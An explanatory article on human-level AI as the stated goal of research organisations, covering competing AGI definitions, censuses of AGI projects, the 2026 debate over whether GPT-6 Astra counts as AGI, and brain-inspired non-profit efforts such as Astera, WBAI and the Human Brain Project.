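# Human-level artificial intelligence as the stated goal of research organisations

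## What human-level AI means as a goal, and who has set out to build it

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that matches people across the range of intellectual tasks, however it works internally. Many researchers expect it to arrive eventually. A smaller number of organisations, the best known being OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say they are trying to build it, and they hire, raise money and plan experiments accordingly.

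A machine can meet the definition without thinking as people do. A chess program searches through vast numbers of positions where a grandmaster relies on intuition, yet it can play at the grandmaster's level or above. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) uses chess to distinguish human-level performance from human-like thought. It also distinguishes human-level AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that can reason and act across a wide range of domains. Strictly speaking, the term refers only to breadth, so a system could be general without being very clever. In practice, most organisations use AGI to mean human-level AI, though their definitions differ. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

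An organisation targets human-level AI directly if it states this as its aim and plans its research around it. Human-level AI could also come as a by-product. A company might improve a translation system, then a coding assistant, then a research tool, each for its own customers, and eventually find that the latest version could do more or less everything. OpenAI's documents show the difference. When its founders announced the laboratory in December 2015, they wrote that human-level AI might come within reach at an unpredictable date, and that they wanted a leading institution to exist by then that would put the public first. OpenAI's 2018 Charter went further, promising to "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", though OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so.

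An organisation can state an aim without working towards it, so "AGI project" here means a research and development effort that both states AGI as its aim and shows work towards it. The second condition excludes many efforts, including 39 that Fitzgerald and colleagues found while counting AGI projects in 2020, which advertised a focus on AGI but showed little or no research on it. Some may have been working in private, but the three researchers suspected that others used the term to attract attention.

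### What each definition would count as success

OpenAI defines its goal of AGI by the work machines can do. Its Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". 吴 (2026) points out in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that this definition combines broad coverage of jobs, better-than-human results and a high degree of autonomy, and leaves out consciousness, emotion and human-style thinking.

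The wording requires a system to "outperform" humans, so one that only equalled the average worker at everything would fall short. "Most" could mean most occupations, most hours or most of the wage bill. A system that works only on a computer might take over most office tasks but fail on any count that includes nursing, plumbing and harvesting.

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the theorist Marcus Hutter left jobs out of the matter altogether. In *Universal Intelligence*, which they published in 2007, they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they write it as a sum over environments:

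Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment that some computer program could generate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight. An agent scores well by doing well in nearly all environments, with the simple ones counting most.

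The sum does not define a human level. A laboratory could place people on the scale and count anything above them as a success, but every score would be an approximation because no general procedure computes K exactly. The formula does define the top of the scale. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter devised, reaches this maximum but would need infinite computing power to do so. The formula gives a laboratory little help in deciding whether to stop, but it does make precise the idea that generality means competence in environments the designers did not prepare for.

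In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, replace a single threshold for AGI with a series of levels, and grade performance and breadth separately. A general system is "emerging" if it equals or somewhat beats an unskilled person, "competent" if it reaches the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it beats everyone. They rate the ChatGPT of 2023 as "emerging" and think "competent" comes closest to what many earlier writers meant by AGI. They grade what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it, so a capable model that has never left the laboratory counts. A measure based on economic output would count it only after employers put it to use.

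A fourth approach comes from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a well-educated adult as the yardstick and divides the mind into ten abilities, following a model that psychologists built from decades of human test results. The abilities include mathematics, visual processing, working memory and the storage of new long-term memories. Each counts for 10% of the total, though other weightings are possible. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, and both scored roughly zero for storing long-term memories. The separate scores are more informative than the total, since a system cannot make up for a missing ability by excelling at another.

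These four definitions would give different verdicts on a hypothetical model that does nearly any desk job well for a day but forgets everything overnight and reads a well-kept notebook each morning. It might qualify under OpenAI's wording, since it does the work. Hendrycks and colleagues would score it at 90% at most, because they treat the notebook as a workaround that hides a gap in its memory. For Morris and colleagues, much would depend on how well it learned new skills from its notes compared with skilled adults. Legg and Hutter would add up its rewards, which would be lower wherever forgetting hurt its performance. Reasonable people could defend any of these verdicts, and some critics take the disagreement as a reason not to make AGI a goal at all.

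### How the goal went out of fashion and came back

The goal of human-level AI is older than its definitions. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a two-month summer study for ten people at Dartmouth College, on a subject they named "artificial intelligence". They started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. This was a research programme for human-level AI, but its timetable proved far too optimistic.

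General intelligence proved too hard, and most researchers moved to problems they could solve. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do almost nothing else. People also began to use the term "artificial intelligence" more loosely. By about 2000, according to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), they applied it to chess programs, spam filters and the voice guides in shopping centres.

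In 2001 a group of researchers who wanted to revive the field's old ambition were planning a book together but could not agree on a title. They rejected "Real AI", and nobody much liked "Synthetic Intelligence". Legg, who had just finished his master's degree, suggested "artificial general intelligence" on the group's mailing list, partly because the initials were easy to say. Pei Wang, Peter Voss and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, also joined the discussion. The group settled on the name in 2002, and a series of workshops from 2006 spread it among researchers. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on military technology, but hardly anyone had read it. He pointed out his earlier use in an online discussion around 2005.

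Several of the people who named AGI in that discussion then tried to build it. Wang leads the NARS project at Temple University, and Voss founded a company, AGi3, with the long-term goal of developing and selling AGI. Legg had the most success. He founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a non-profit and has since changed its legal form. Until then, AGI research had mostly been done by small groups and as academic side projects. DeepMind and OpenAI devoted large staffs and a great deal of computing power to it.

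### Two censuses of AGI projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think-tank that studies threats to civilisation, has twice tried to count the projects to build human-level AI. Baum (2017) identified 45 active projects in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, and Fitzgerald and colleagues identified 72 in the second report.

The researchers worked from public material: scholarly papers, project websites, press articles, conference proceedings, earlier surveys and keyword searches. In 2020 they added Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, and GitHub, where programmers share code, and followed up tips from readers of the first report. They counted a project as active if it had released anything publicly in the previous three years, even a blog post. A project qualified if it called itself an AGI project or researched something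 that people consider to be AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. This rule is slightly looser than requiring a stated aim. The researchers then used a fair amount of judgement to sort the projects by institution, goals, safety, military connections, size and a few other attributes.

The second search was wider, so Fitzgerald and colleagues redid the 2017 count. The table gives all three sets of figures, using the 2020 sorting rules throughout.

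| | 2017 census | 2017, new count | 2020 census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries with a presence | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| Private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Universities | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Humanitarian goals | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectual goals | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Military connections | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Large projects | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The middle column shows that the field grew much less between 2017 and 2020 than the rise from 45 to 72 projects suggests. Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 list, 24 were already active in 2017, and 26 were found only through the new search methods. Over those three years, 13 projects stopped and 15 began.

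The projects' institutions did change, with six fewer projects based in universities and seven more in private companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute the academic decline mainly to project leaders retiring or moving on to other AI work, which suggests that many of these efforts depended on one person. Six of the 2020 projects were in non-profits, six in listed companies, three in government bodies and seven in no institution. Four projects, including OpenAI, fall under two types, so the counts for all types add up to more than 72. The United States led 32 projects, China five and Britain four.

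Thirty-eight projects said they wanted to benefit humanity, for instance by curing disease or ending poverty, and 26 gave intellectual reasons. Only three named profit, although 45 were in for-profit companies. The researchers recorded only explicit statements, so a company that marketed its AGI work to business customers without stating that its goal was profit was not counted as having a profit goal. The figures therefore measure what organisations want people to think their purpose is. They are still informative, since three of the corporate projects explicitly rejected profit as a goal.

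Eighteen projects had dedicated safety work under way, 12 acknowledged the problem without working on it, and four dismissed it. The other 38 had published nothing from which the researchers could judge. Fitzgerald and colleagues lean towards reading this silence as neglect, but a five-person start-up may just not have written about its safety work yet.

Both reports describe two clusters: corporate projects that state humanitarian goals and engage with safety, and academic projects that pursue knowledge and do not engage with safety. The difference in goals is well supported, as 12 of the 15 academic projects gave intellectual reasons and 26 of the 45 corporate projects gave humanitarian ones. The difference in safety engagement is much weaker, at least by 2020. Of the 42 purely corporate projects, 19 (45%) engaged with safety or at least acknowledged it, compared with five of the 13 purely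 academic projects (38%). One more academic project doing so would have closed the gap. Fitzgerald and colleagues also identify another group, mostly small companies, that did not engage with safety, so a project's corporate status is a poor indicator of whether it takes care over safety.

The researchers found military connections in only nine projects. Most were modest, typically a grant for basic research from an American defence agency such as DARPA. The exceptions were Cyc, a Texan company's long-running attempt to write down common-sense knowledge, which had done terrorism analysis for the US government, and Soar, a University of Michigan project with a spin-off that advertises tactical applications. The researchers could not tell whether another 61 projects had military connections, and their search of public documents would not have found secret programmes.

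In 2020, thirty of the listed projects had about five full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. Only four counted as large, with roughly 50 or more: DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The last two, both in Lausanne, hoped to reach general intelligence by simulating the brain in software.

The treatment of deep learning, the technique of training large artificial neural networks on data, also dates the census. The researchers left out every deep-learning project that did not explicitly aim at AGI, because the technique was already so widespread that including them all would have swamped the list. They wrote that the picture would look substantially different if AGI could come from these techniques. The leading general systems of 2026 are deep-learning systems. A census of stated aims will always miss projects that might produce AGI as a by-product of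 other work, and in this case those projects were in the busiest part of the field.

The counts are also limited because the searches were in English, relied on public statements and are now out of date. Six of the projects active in 2017 became visible only later, so 72 is a lower bound even for its own year. Two of today's main developers, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, appear in neither report because they were founded in 2021 and 2023.

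### The new independent laboratories

More recent figures instead count "neolabs", independent research companies, usually with founders from one of the big laboratories, that put long-term technical work ahead of early sales. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 neolabs in two years, with $23 billion raised between them. Fewer than 35% of the 29 had a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published any code. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* reports more than 40 such companies raising $40 billion over three years. The longer period explains some of the difference, and a looser definition perhaps explains the rest. Radical Ventures is an investment firm and benefits from a boom in start-ups.

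Neither number can be used to update the census, because a neolab need not be an AGI project. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, which former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati founded, raised $2 billion and says it wants AI to extend human will and judgement. Safe Superintelligence, by contrast, is a very clear case of a direct target. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started it in June 2024, and the company says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Its reported funding has reached $8 billion. If *The Economist*'s total includes all of that, the company accounts for over a third of it.

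Ineffable Intelligence has the same goal but a more specific plan for reaching it. According to Kahn (2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*), the start-up is valued at $5 billion and wants to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. David Silver, one of its founders, led much of that work at DeepMind. Both companies have moved their stated goal past human level, so AGI, on most definitions, would be a stage on the way to it.

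### The announcement that AGI has arrived

The definitions took on practical importance in September 2026, when two people with a large stake in the answer said that somebody had reached the goal. On 3 September OpenAI released its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but left users to decide about Astra. According to 虎嗅网, when a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied that the term no longer affected the company's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level, even spiritual, idea. Not long before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an extremely ill-defined term.

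Three days later Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he named Astra as the system that had achieved it, and that the stock market barely reacted. In the same post, according to The Next Web (2026), Huang said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on their way. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the firm that built the data centre in question, who had just called its home town "the birthplace of AGI". *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) records Huang making the same claim in March, months before Astra came out, which, if correct, would mean that AGI had arrived before Astra.

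The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs the conference and journal that grew out of the revival of the 2000s, published a more careful assessment. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and compares Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These range from Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to Nilsson's employment test, in which it has to do ordinary jobs.

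The results are uneven. By OpenAI's own figures, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which covers ordinary computer use. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office routines. For Turing's game, the Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. Some of the abilities on the lists had no Astra test.

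The Society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. A company's systems can do a great deal between them without any one of them being general. OpenAI had just disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, but a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

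Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up the hardest list in the comparison. It has ten very different tasks, and a system should complete eight to give strong evidence of generality. Forrester, a consultancy that thinks AGI has arrived in a barely competent form, objects that several of the ten look more like superintelligence. The objection is fair, because the list includes writing books of Pulitzer standard and making discoveries of Nobel standard, and a test that hardly any human would pass does not measure human-level AI. But the objection does not support Huang's claim, which came with no test.

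Much of the excitement rested on GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, guess the aim, work out the rules and then win. People can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the benchmark, reports the 99.9% under one set of conditions and a less well-known 62.7% under another.

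The conditions differ in what the model may carry from one move to the next. In the Standard harness (a harness is the software that connects a model to a test), Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses OpenAI's method of compressing long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% with this second harness. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort. With only its notes, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. With its reasoning preserved, it never scored below 96.7%, even at the setting with no extra reasoning. The most natural interpretation is that the 37-point gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is largely due to memory, since the model can work these games out but loses its place when it has to rely on its own notes.

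Testing Astra with better memory support is fair, since people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and customers will use Astra with its memory features switched on. The 99.9% is a true score for the model together with the system around it. The 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model faces the same conditions. The lower score is awkward for anyone announcing AGI, because ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark under the Standard conditions, and Astra had not done so.

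Passing would not have settled whether Astra is AGI either. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, which surprised the designers, who had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. But the games are closed worlds with fixed rules, and "any skill" covers much more. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh said that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, and that the "general" in AGI probably means no single test will ever be enough.

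Newer models have already overtaken Astra. By 19 November, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #195*, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The business-school professor Ethan Mollick tried Fable before its launch and, unlike Huang and Brockman, said what he was testing for. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, he defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He concludes that Fable is "almost" there but still falls well behind people in important areas. His definition leaves out the physical world, dealings with other people and, as he says, most actual jobs, all of which OpenAI's 2018 wording would include.

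## How non-profit projects join universities, companies and donors

Companies built GPT-6 Astra and the other systems in the dispute over whether AGI has arrived. A smaller group of projects, in foundations, universities and state institutes, pursues human-level AI without having to sell it, as OpenAI did at first. Other non-profits, such as LawZero, aim to build safer kinds of system instead. The projects pursuing human-level AI need money, researchers and data, which they usually get from different partners. The partners' agreements determine who owns the results and who can end the work.

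### A laboratory inside a private foundation

The Astera Institute in Emeryville, California, funds its own AGI laboratory and employs its staff. Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune from the cryptocurrency projects Ripple and Stellar, founded it in 2020 with his spouse, the biologist Seemay Chou. In December 2025 Astera (2025) committed at least $600 million over ten years to a new neuroscience programme. Two months later McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, promised more than $1 billion over a decade for AGI. QOSHE's *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), a copy of a Forbes profile, counts the two sums separately, for a total of at least $1.6 billion, and puts McCaleb's fortune at about $3.9 billion. A recruitment listing, Built In SF's *Astera*, gives the foundation's endowment as $2.5 billion. If so,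 Astera already has enough to meet both commitments, unless much of the endowment is in cryptocurrency and the price collapses.

Most AI research and funding now goes into ever larger transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and its rivals. McCaleb accepts that this will probably keep producing results. His scientific argument for looking elsewhere is that a field that improves one design in small steps can end up with the best version of that design and never find a better one. The brain is an obvious place to look for alternatives because it learns from a few examples, keeps learning throughout life and, as Astera points out, runs on roughly 20 watts.

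Doris Tsao, who came from the University of California, Berkeley, leads Astera's neuroscience work. Her team plans to record activity from large numbers of neurons, first in mice and later in monkeys and people. The researchers want to identify the units from which a brain builds its picture of the world, and the rules for combining them. They will then try to write patterns of activity into an animal's brain. If they have identified the units and rules correctly, the animal should perceive what each pattern represents. Astera acknowledges that the existence of such units and rules is still a hypothesis.

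Dileep George, who previously worked at Google DeepMind, leads the AGI team. His job is to turn the findings of Tsao's group into software and to send the group questions for its next experiments. He hopes to have 30 researchers by the end of 2026. An Astera job advertisement, copied in Findroles' *Astera Institute*, describes a plan to grow from about 20 scientists and engineers to more than 100 over several years, with recruits from AI companies and universities.

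Astera owns everything its staff produce, including the unfinished work of people who leave, and commits to publishing it. The current version of its Open Science Policy (Astera, 2025), released on the same day as the neuroscience plan, bars researchers from spending Astera's time or money on journal articles and from naming the institute as their affiliation on one. They must release code, data and text as soon as others could reuse them, under licences that let anyone do so. University scientists who work with Astera can still write a journal article if Astera's staff have published their own part first. Astera concedes that the policy may put off researchers who need a conventional publication record, but says that the benefit to society comes before individual careers.

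The leader of each research division at Astera has "CEO-like authority" (McCaleb and Chou, 2026, *Sharpening Astera's focus*), while the foundation supplies the money and administration. McCaleb both funds the neuroscience and AGI side and runs it as chief executive. He could presumably close the laboratory if he lost interest, and no investor or funding agency could overrule him.

The published results are modest so far. In 2025 Obelisk, the team that has run Astera's AGI research since 2020, trained an agent to plan before acting. *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (Obelisk Team, 2025) describes the agent in a simple grid world, among zombies that harm it on contact. The agent has one block, which can either kill a single creature or break open a door. One door leads to a cow, which is a distraction, and the other leads to "angels" that kill zombies.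 The best move is to use the block on the angels' door.

The agent had met zombies, angels and breakable doors in training, but never all in the same task, so it could not have memorised the answer. It made three imaginary attempts, using a learned model of how the world responds, and then one real attempt of 30 steps. To encourage planning, the team kept generating new training tasks and selected the 10% on which the agent improved most between its first imaginary attempt and its real one. As this training went on, scores rose on the real attempt and fell on the first imaginary one, so the agent was benefiting from the imaginary attempts.

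This neatly demonstrates an idea on a very small scale. The score levelled off well below the maximum of 8. The researchers fixed the number of rehearsals, and during training the agent rehearsed in the simulator and switched to its own model of the world only for the test. They say that an ordinary learning agent could quickly master the same task if allowed to practise it. The work was done before George arrived, so it is poor evidence about what his team might do.

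### A coordinating non-profit

Japan's Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), a non-profit founded in August 2015, has far less money than Astera and relies on people employed elsewhere. *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (Arakawa and Yamakawa, 2016) gives its purpose as supporting research towards AI with human-like abilities by studying the architecture of the whole brain. Its chairman, Hiroshi Yamakawa, also has posts at the University of Tokyo and at RIKEN, Japan's national research institute. When the Future of Life Institute interviewed him for *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he also ran the AI laboratory of Dwango, an internet company. He described the non-profit's role as promoting the field as a whole, so that AGI would become a public good built through open collaboration. People involved in WBAI expected human-level AI around 2030, on average.

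The initiative's main contribution is a method for dividing the work between neuroscientists and programmers. There are far too many possible AGI designs to search, and copying the brain's layout would rule most of them out. But hardly anyone knows enough about both neuroscience and programming to do the copying. In *The whole brain architecture approach*, Yamakawa (2021) therefore has neuroscientists write a specification that programmers can follow without knowing much about the brain.

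The neuroscientists first map the anatomy as a network of circuits and the bundles of nerve fibres between them. The smallest circuit on the map is a group of neurons of the same type in the same place. A map that showed only large organs such as the hippocampus would give a programmer too little detail, and one that included the chemistry inside each cell would take too much computing power to run. The map mainly uses human data for the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, but it often has to use data from monkeys and rodents for other regions, so Yamakawa calls the result "chimeric".

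They then assign functions to the circuits. They pick a region, decide its overall job, and list as many ways as they can to split that job into smaller ones that fit the wiring. They discard any that conflict with what is known from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or the development of the brain. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, are a well-known example. A standard learning program has one part that estimates how good each action would be and another that works out how far the reward differed from the prediction. Yamakawa matches the first part to a circuit in the striatum and the second to a circuit that releases dopamine, so the program's error signal corresponds to the brain's dopamine signal.

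Programmers build a module for each function and connect the modules as the map shows. Systems made of many learning parts are hard to control, so the programmers start with simple hand-written rules and replace these with learning modules one at a time. Later they merge programs written for different tasks, combining any modules for the same brain region so that what the system learns in one task is available in the other. Finally they check the software against the brain, for instance by disabling a part and seeing whether the system fails as a patient with a similar injury would.

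The method's weak point is assigning functions to parts of the brain, because several accounts can fit the same wiring. WBAI's database accepts contradictory accounts as long as each has support in the scientific literature. Yamakawa admits that a brain may not divide neatly into parts as if an engineer had designed it, but he argues that natural selection tends to give parts a purpose. This is true of hearts and kidneys but less clearly true of every small circuit in the cortex. Merging the programs, which generality depends on, was still only planned in 2021. By then researchers had used the method to work out which circuits in one region track an animal's position as it moves, and had applied it to signals between areas of the neocortex. They had also begun work on eye movements and several other functions.

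WBAI has corporate supporters, but its public award and crowdfunding are small. *Calling for Applications* (Yamakawa, 2025) advertised its yearly award for research on brain-inspired AGI, worth 50,000 yen, or a few hundred dollars. Its monthly crowdfunding campaign, which ran for three years and included the progress report *2024年5月版WBAI研究開発進捗報告* (ymkw, 2024), shows seven supporters. The universities and companies that pay the researchers' salaries bear most of the cost. They generally keep the rights to their own work, and any of them can withdraw but cannot stop the others.

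### A state-backed institute with university partners

Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government AGI project in 2020 and took this as a sign that no government was aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. That year Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision researcher, left the University of California, Los Angeles, for China and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. China's science ministry and the Beijing city government back the institute, which Peking University and Tsinghua University helped to set up. The institute employs its own researchers, some of whom also hold university posts, and trains doctoral students jointly with its partners.

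Zhu shares Astera's doubts about scaling. He says large language models use big data for small tasks, and he wants systems that do big tasks with small data, as a child does. In January 2024 the institute presented Tong Tong, a simulated girl in a virtual home, and claimed that she had abilities like those of a three- or four-year-old. Her designers gave her a set of values from which she generates her own tasks, without waiting for instructions. In demonstrations she straightened a crooked picture and fetched a towel to wipe up spilt milk. The institute's researchers have also published a proposed test for AGI, the Tong Test, which measures an agent's values as well as its abilities in a simulated world.

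The demonstrations show what the designers were aiming for, but they do not establish that Tong Tong is comparable to a three-year-old child. A three-year-old copes with homes that nobody has programmed, and with hunger, strangers and other children. A fair comparison would test Tong Tong in settings that the designers had not seen.

The institute's researchers publish in international conferences and journals, often with university co-authors. Under Chinese patent law, an employer normally owns the inventions that staff make as part of their job, so when a researcher holds two posts, ownership depends on the contract. The state has the most control over whether the work continues, and Zhu has encouraged its interest. In 2023, as a member of China's main political advisory body, he urged the country to give AGI the priority it had once given to nuclear weapons and satellites. State interest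 could bring steady funding for decades, but it also makes people at the institute unlikely to decide that AGI should wait.

### A public research consortium

The Human Brain Project was much larger and involved many more institutions. In 2013 the European Commission chose it as one of two scientific "flagships", each eligible for up to €1 billion over ten years. It ran from October 2013 to September 2023 and cost about €607 million. The European Union paid €406 million of this, and national governments and the participating institutions covered most of the rest. More than 500 scientists took part, nearly all employed by their own universities, hospitals or research centres.

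The founders of the Human Brain Project talked about medicine, neuroscience and computing more than about AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues count it as an AGI project because they treat a working simulation of a brain as a kind of AGI. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist in Lausanne who led the project at first, had said in 2009 that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. The project planned to gather data on the brain at every level, from molecules upwards, and combine them in a supercomputer simulation.

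Many neuroscientists thought the plan premature. The dispute became public in July 2014, after the leadership had dropped a group of cognitive neuroscientists, who studied how the brain produces thought and behaviour, from the core of the project. More than 150 scientists wrote to the European Commission saying that the project was too narrow and badly run, and threatened to boycott it. Several hundred others also signed the letter. In March 2015 a mediation committee largely agreed with the critics. The project replaced its three-man executive committee, which included Markram, with a broader leadership and brought back cognitive neuroscience.

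The reorganised project shifted from the single great simulation towards tools other scientists could use. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain and a public platform, EBRAINS, that gives researchers access to data and software. It also supported two computers whose hardware imitates networks of neurons, SpiNNaker in Manchester and BrainScaleS in Heidelberg. Doctors in France have been testing its personalised brain models as a guide to epilepsy surgery. Universities and institutes own what they produced, and much of it is freely available through EBRAINS. The platform has continued since the project ended.

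Markram's project did not produce the simulation of a whole human brain that he had originally promised. Yamakawa explained in 2021 that nobody could record the activity of a whole brain in enough detail, and that even with such recordings it would be hard to get from processes in living tissue to the principles by which the brain works. The project did much better as a source of shared tools. The much smaller project in Japan was one beneficiary, since Yamakawa names the EBRAINS atlas as a source for how areas of the human neocortex connect.

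### A foundation tied to a commercial network

OpenCog began in 2008 as an open-source attempt to build AGI. Ben Goertzel, its best-known founder, wanted several methods to work on one shared store of knowledge, so that one could help when another got stuck. These methods included logical reasoning, learning and a mechanism for directing attention. Volunteers, university researchers and staff of Goertzel's companies all contributed code, and a non-profit foundation looked after the project.

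OpenCog never had much money, and in 2017 Goertzel helped start SingularityNET, which raised about $36 million by selling a digital token. The network is a marketplace where developers offer AI services and customers pay for them in the token. It was also meant to fund OpenCog's research, and its founders hoped that many services using one another might eventually form a general intelligence. In 2024 SingularityNET joined two other crypto projects in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, with a common token. Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* introduces Goertzel, who expects AGI in 2029, as the head of SingularityNET, the OpenCog Foundation and the AGI Society.

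Goertzel's roles at SingularityNET and the AGI Society fit together awkwardly. The Society warned against adding up the achievements of different systems, and a marketplace of separate services makes that mistake easier. A collection of services would be general only if it could work out which ones to combine for a task nobody had planned for. Goertzel's researchers are trying to supply that ability with Hyperon, a complete rewrite of OpenCog. So far OpenCog and SingularityNET have produced a good deal of open software and a working marketplace, but nothing that rivals the leading general systems.

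Anyone can copy and change the open code, so nobody can entirely stop work on it. The foundations can stop paying their own staff, and they may have to if the token loses its value. Token holders vote on some decisions, including the 2024 merger. This spreads control more widely than Astera does, but the voters are people who bought tokens, and their interest in the price may differ from the public's interest in AGI.

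### The case for pursuing human-level AI as public science

Supporters believe these projects can learn things about the mind that companies would overlook. McCaleb can justify funding a different approach without showing that transformers will fail. If nearly all the money supports one approach, the world may learn more from a little spent on another than from the same amount added to the first, even if the other approach will probably not succeed.

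McCaleb's account of what current systems lack holds up less well. In February 2026 he wrote that they could not learn continuously as people do and needed massive datasets where a person needs a few examples. By September GPT-6 Astra could work out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median person, though only when the software preserved its earlier reasoning. His complaint about continuous learning therefore still has some force, but the one about data is much weaker. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Forbes that AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" rather than a single sweeping one. He and McCaleb disagree about whether to start again, but some of those breakthroughs could well come from neuroscience.

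Brain-inspired research has also become less neglected. Flourish, which studies real neurons in order to build AI that needs far less power, raised $500 million from Jeff Bezos and several investment firms, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, raised $1 billion for a company that works on models of the physical world. Investors will evidently pay for alternatives to the transformer if they expect a product. A foundation can still fund research with no product in view, such as Tsao's work to explain how neural activity gives rise to conscious experience. That is a better argument for funding neuroscience than for funding AGI. The Human Brain Project's atlas was valuable even though nobody built a brain, and a project that aimed only at the atlas might have produced it sooner.

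McCaleb and Yamakawa also expect brain-like AI to be safer. McCaleb thinks people would have a better chance of understanding it, and Yamakawa thinks it would more easily share human values. Steven Byrnes, a researcher employed by Astera, is less confident. In *New version of Intro to Brain-like AGI Safety*, he calls the safe use of such a system "an open technical problem". He describes the brain as a combination of large-scale learning, mainly in the cortex, and specific reflexes that evolved in older parts such as the hypothalamus. This suggests that the plan could go wrong if engineers copied the learning, which makes a system capable, without the inborn drives that make most people care about one another. Even a complete copy would be only as trustworthy as a person. Astera's *AI Safety* claims more cautiously that finding out whether a brain-like approach is much safer or more dangerous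 than others could steer the whole field, which seems a better reason for doing the research.

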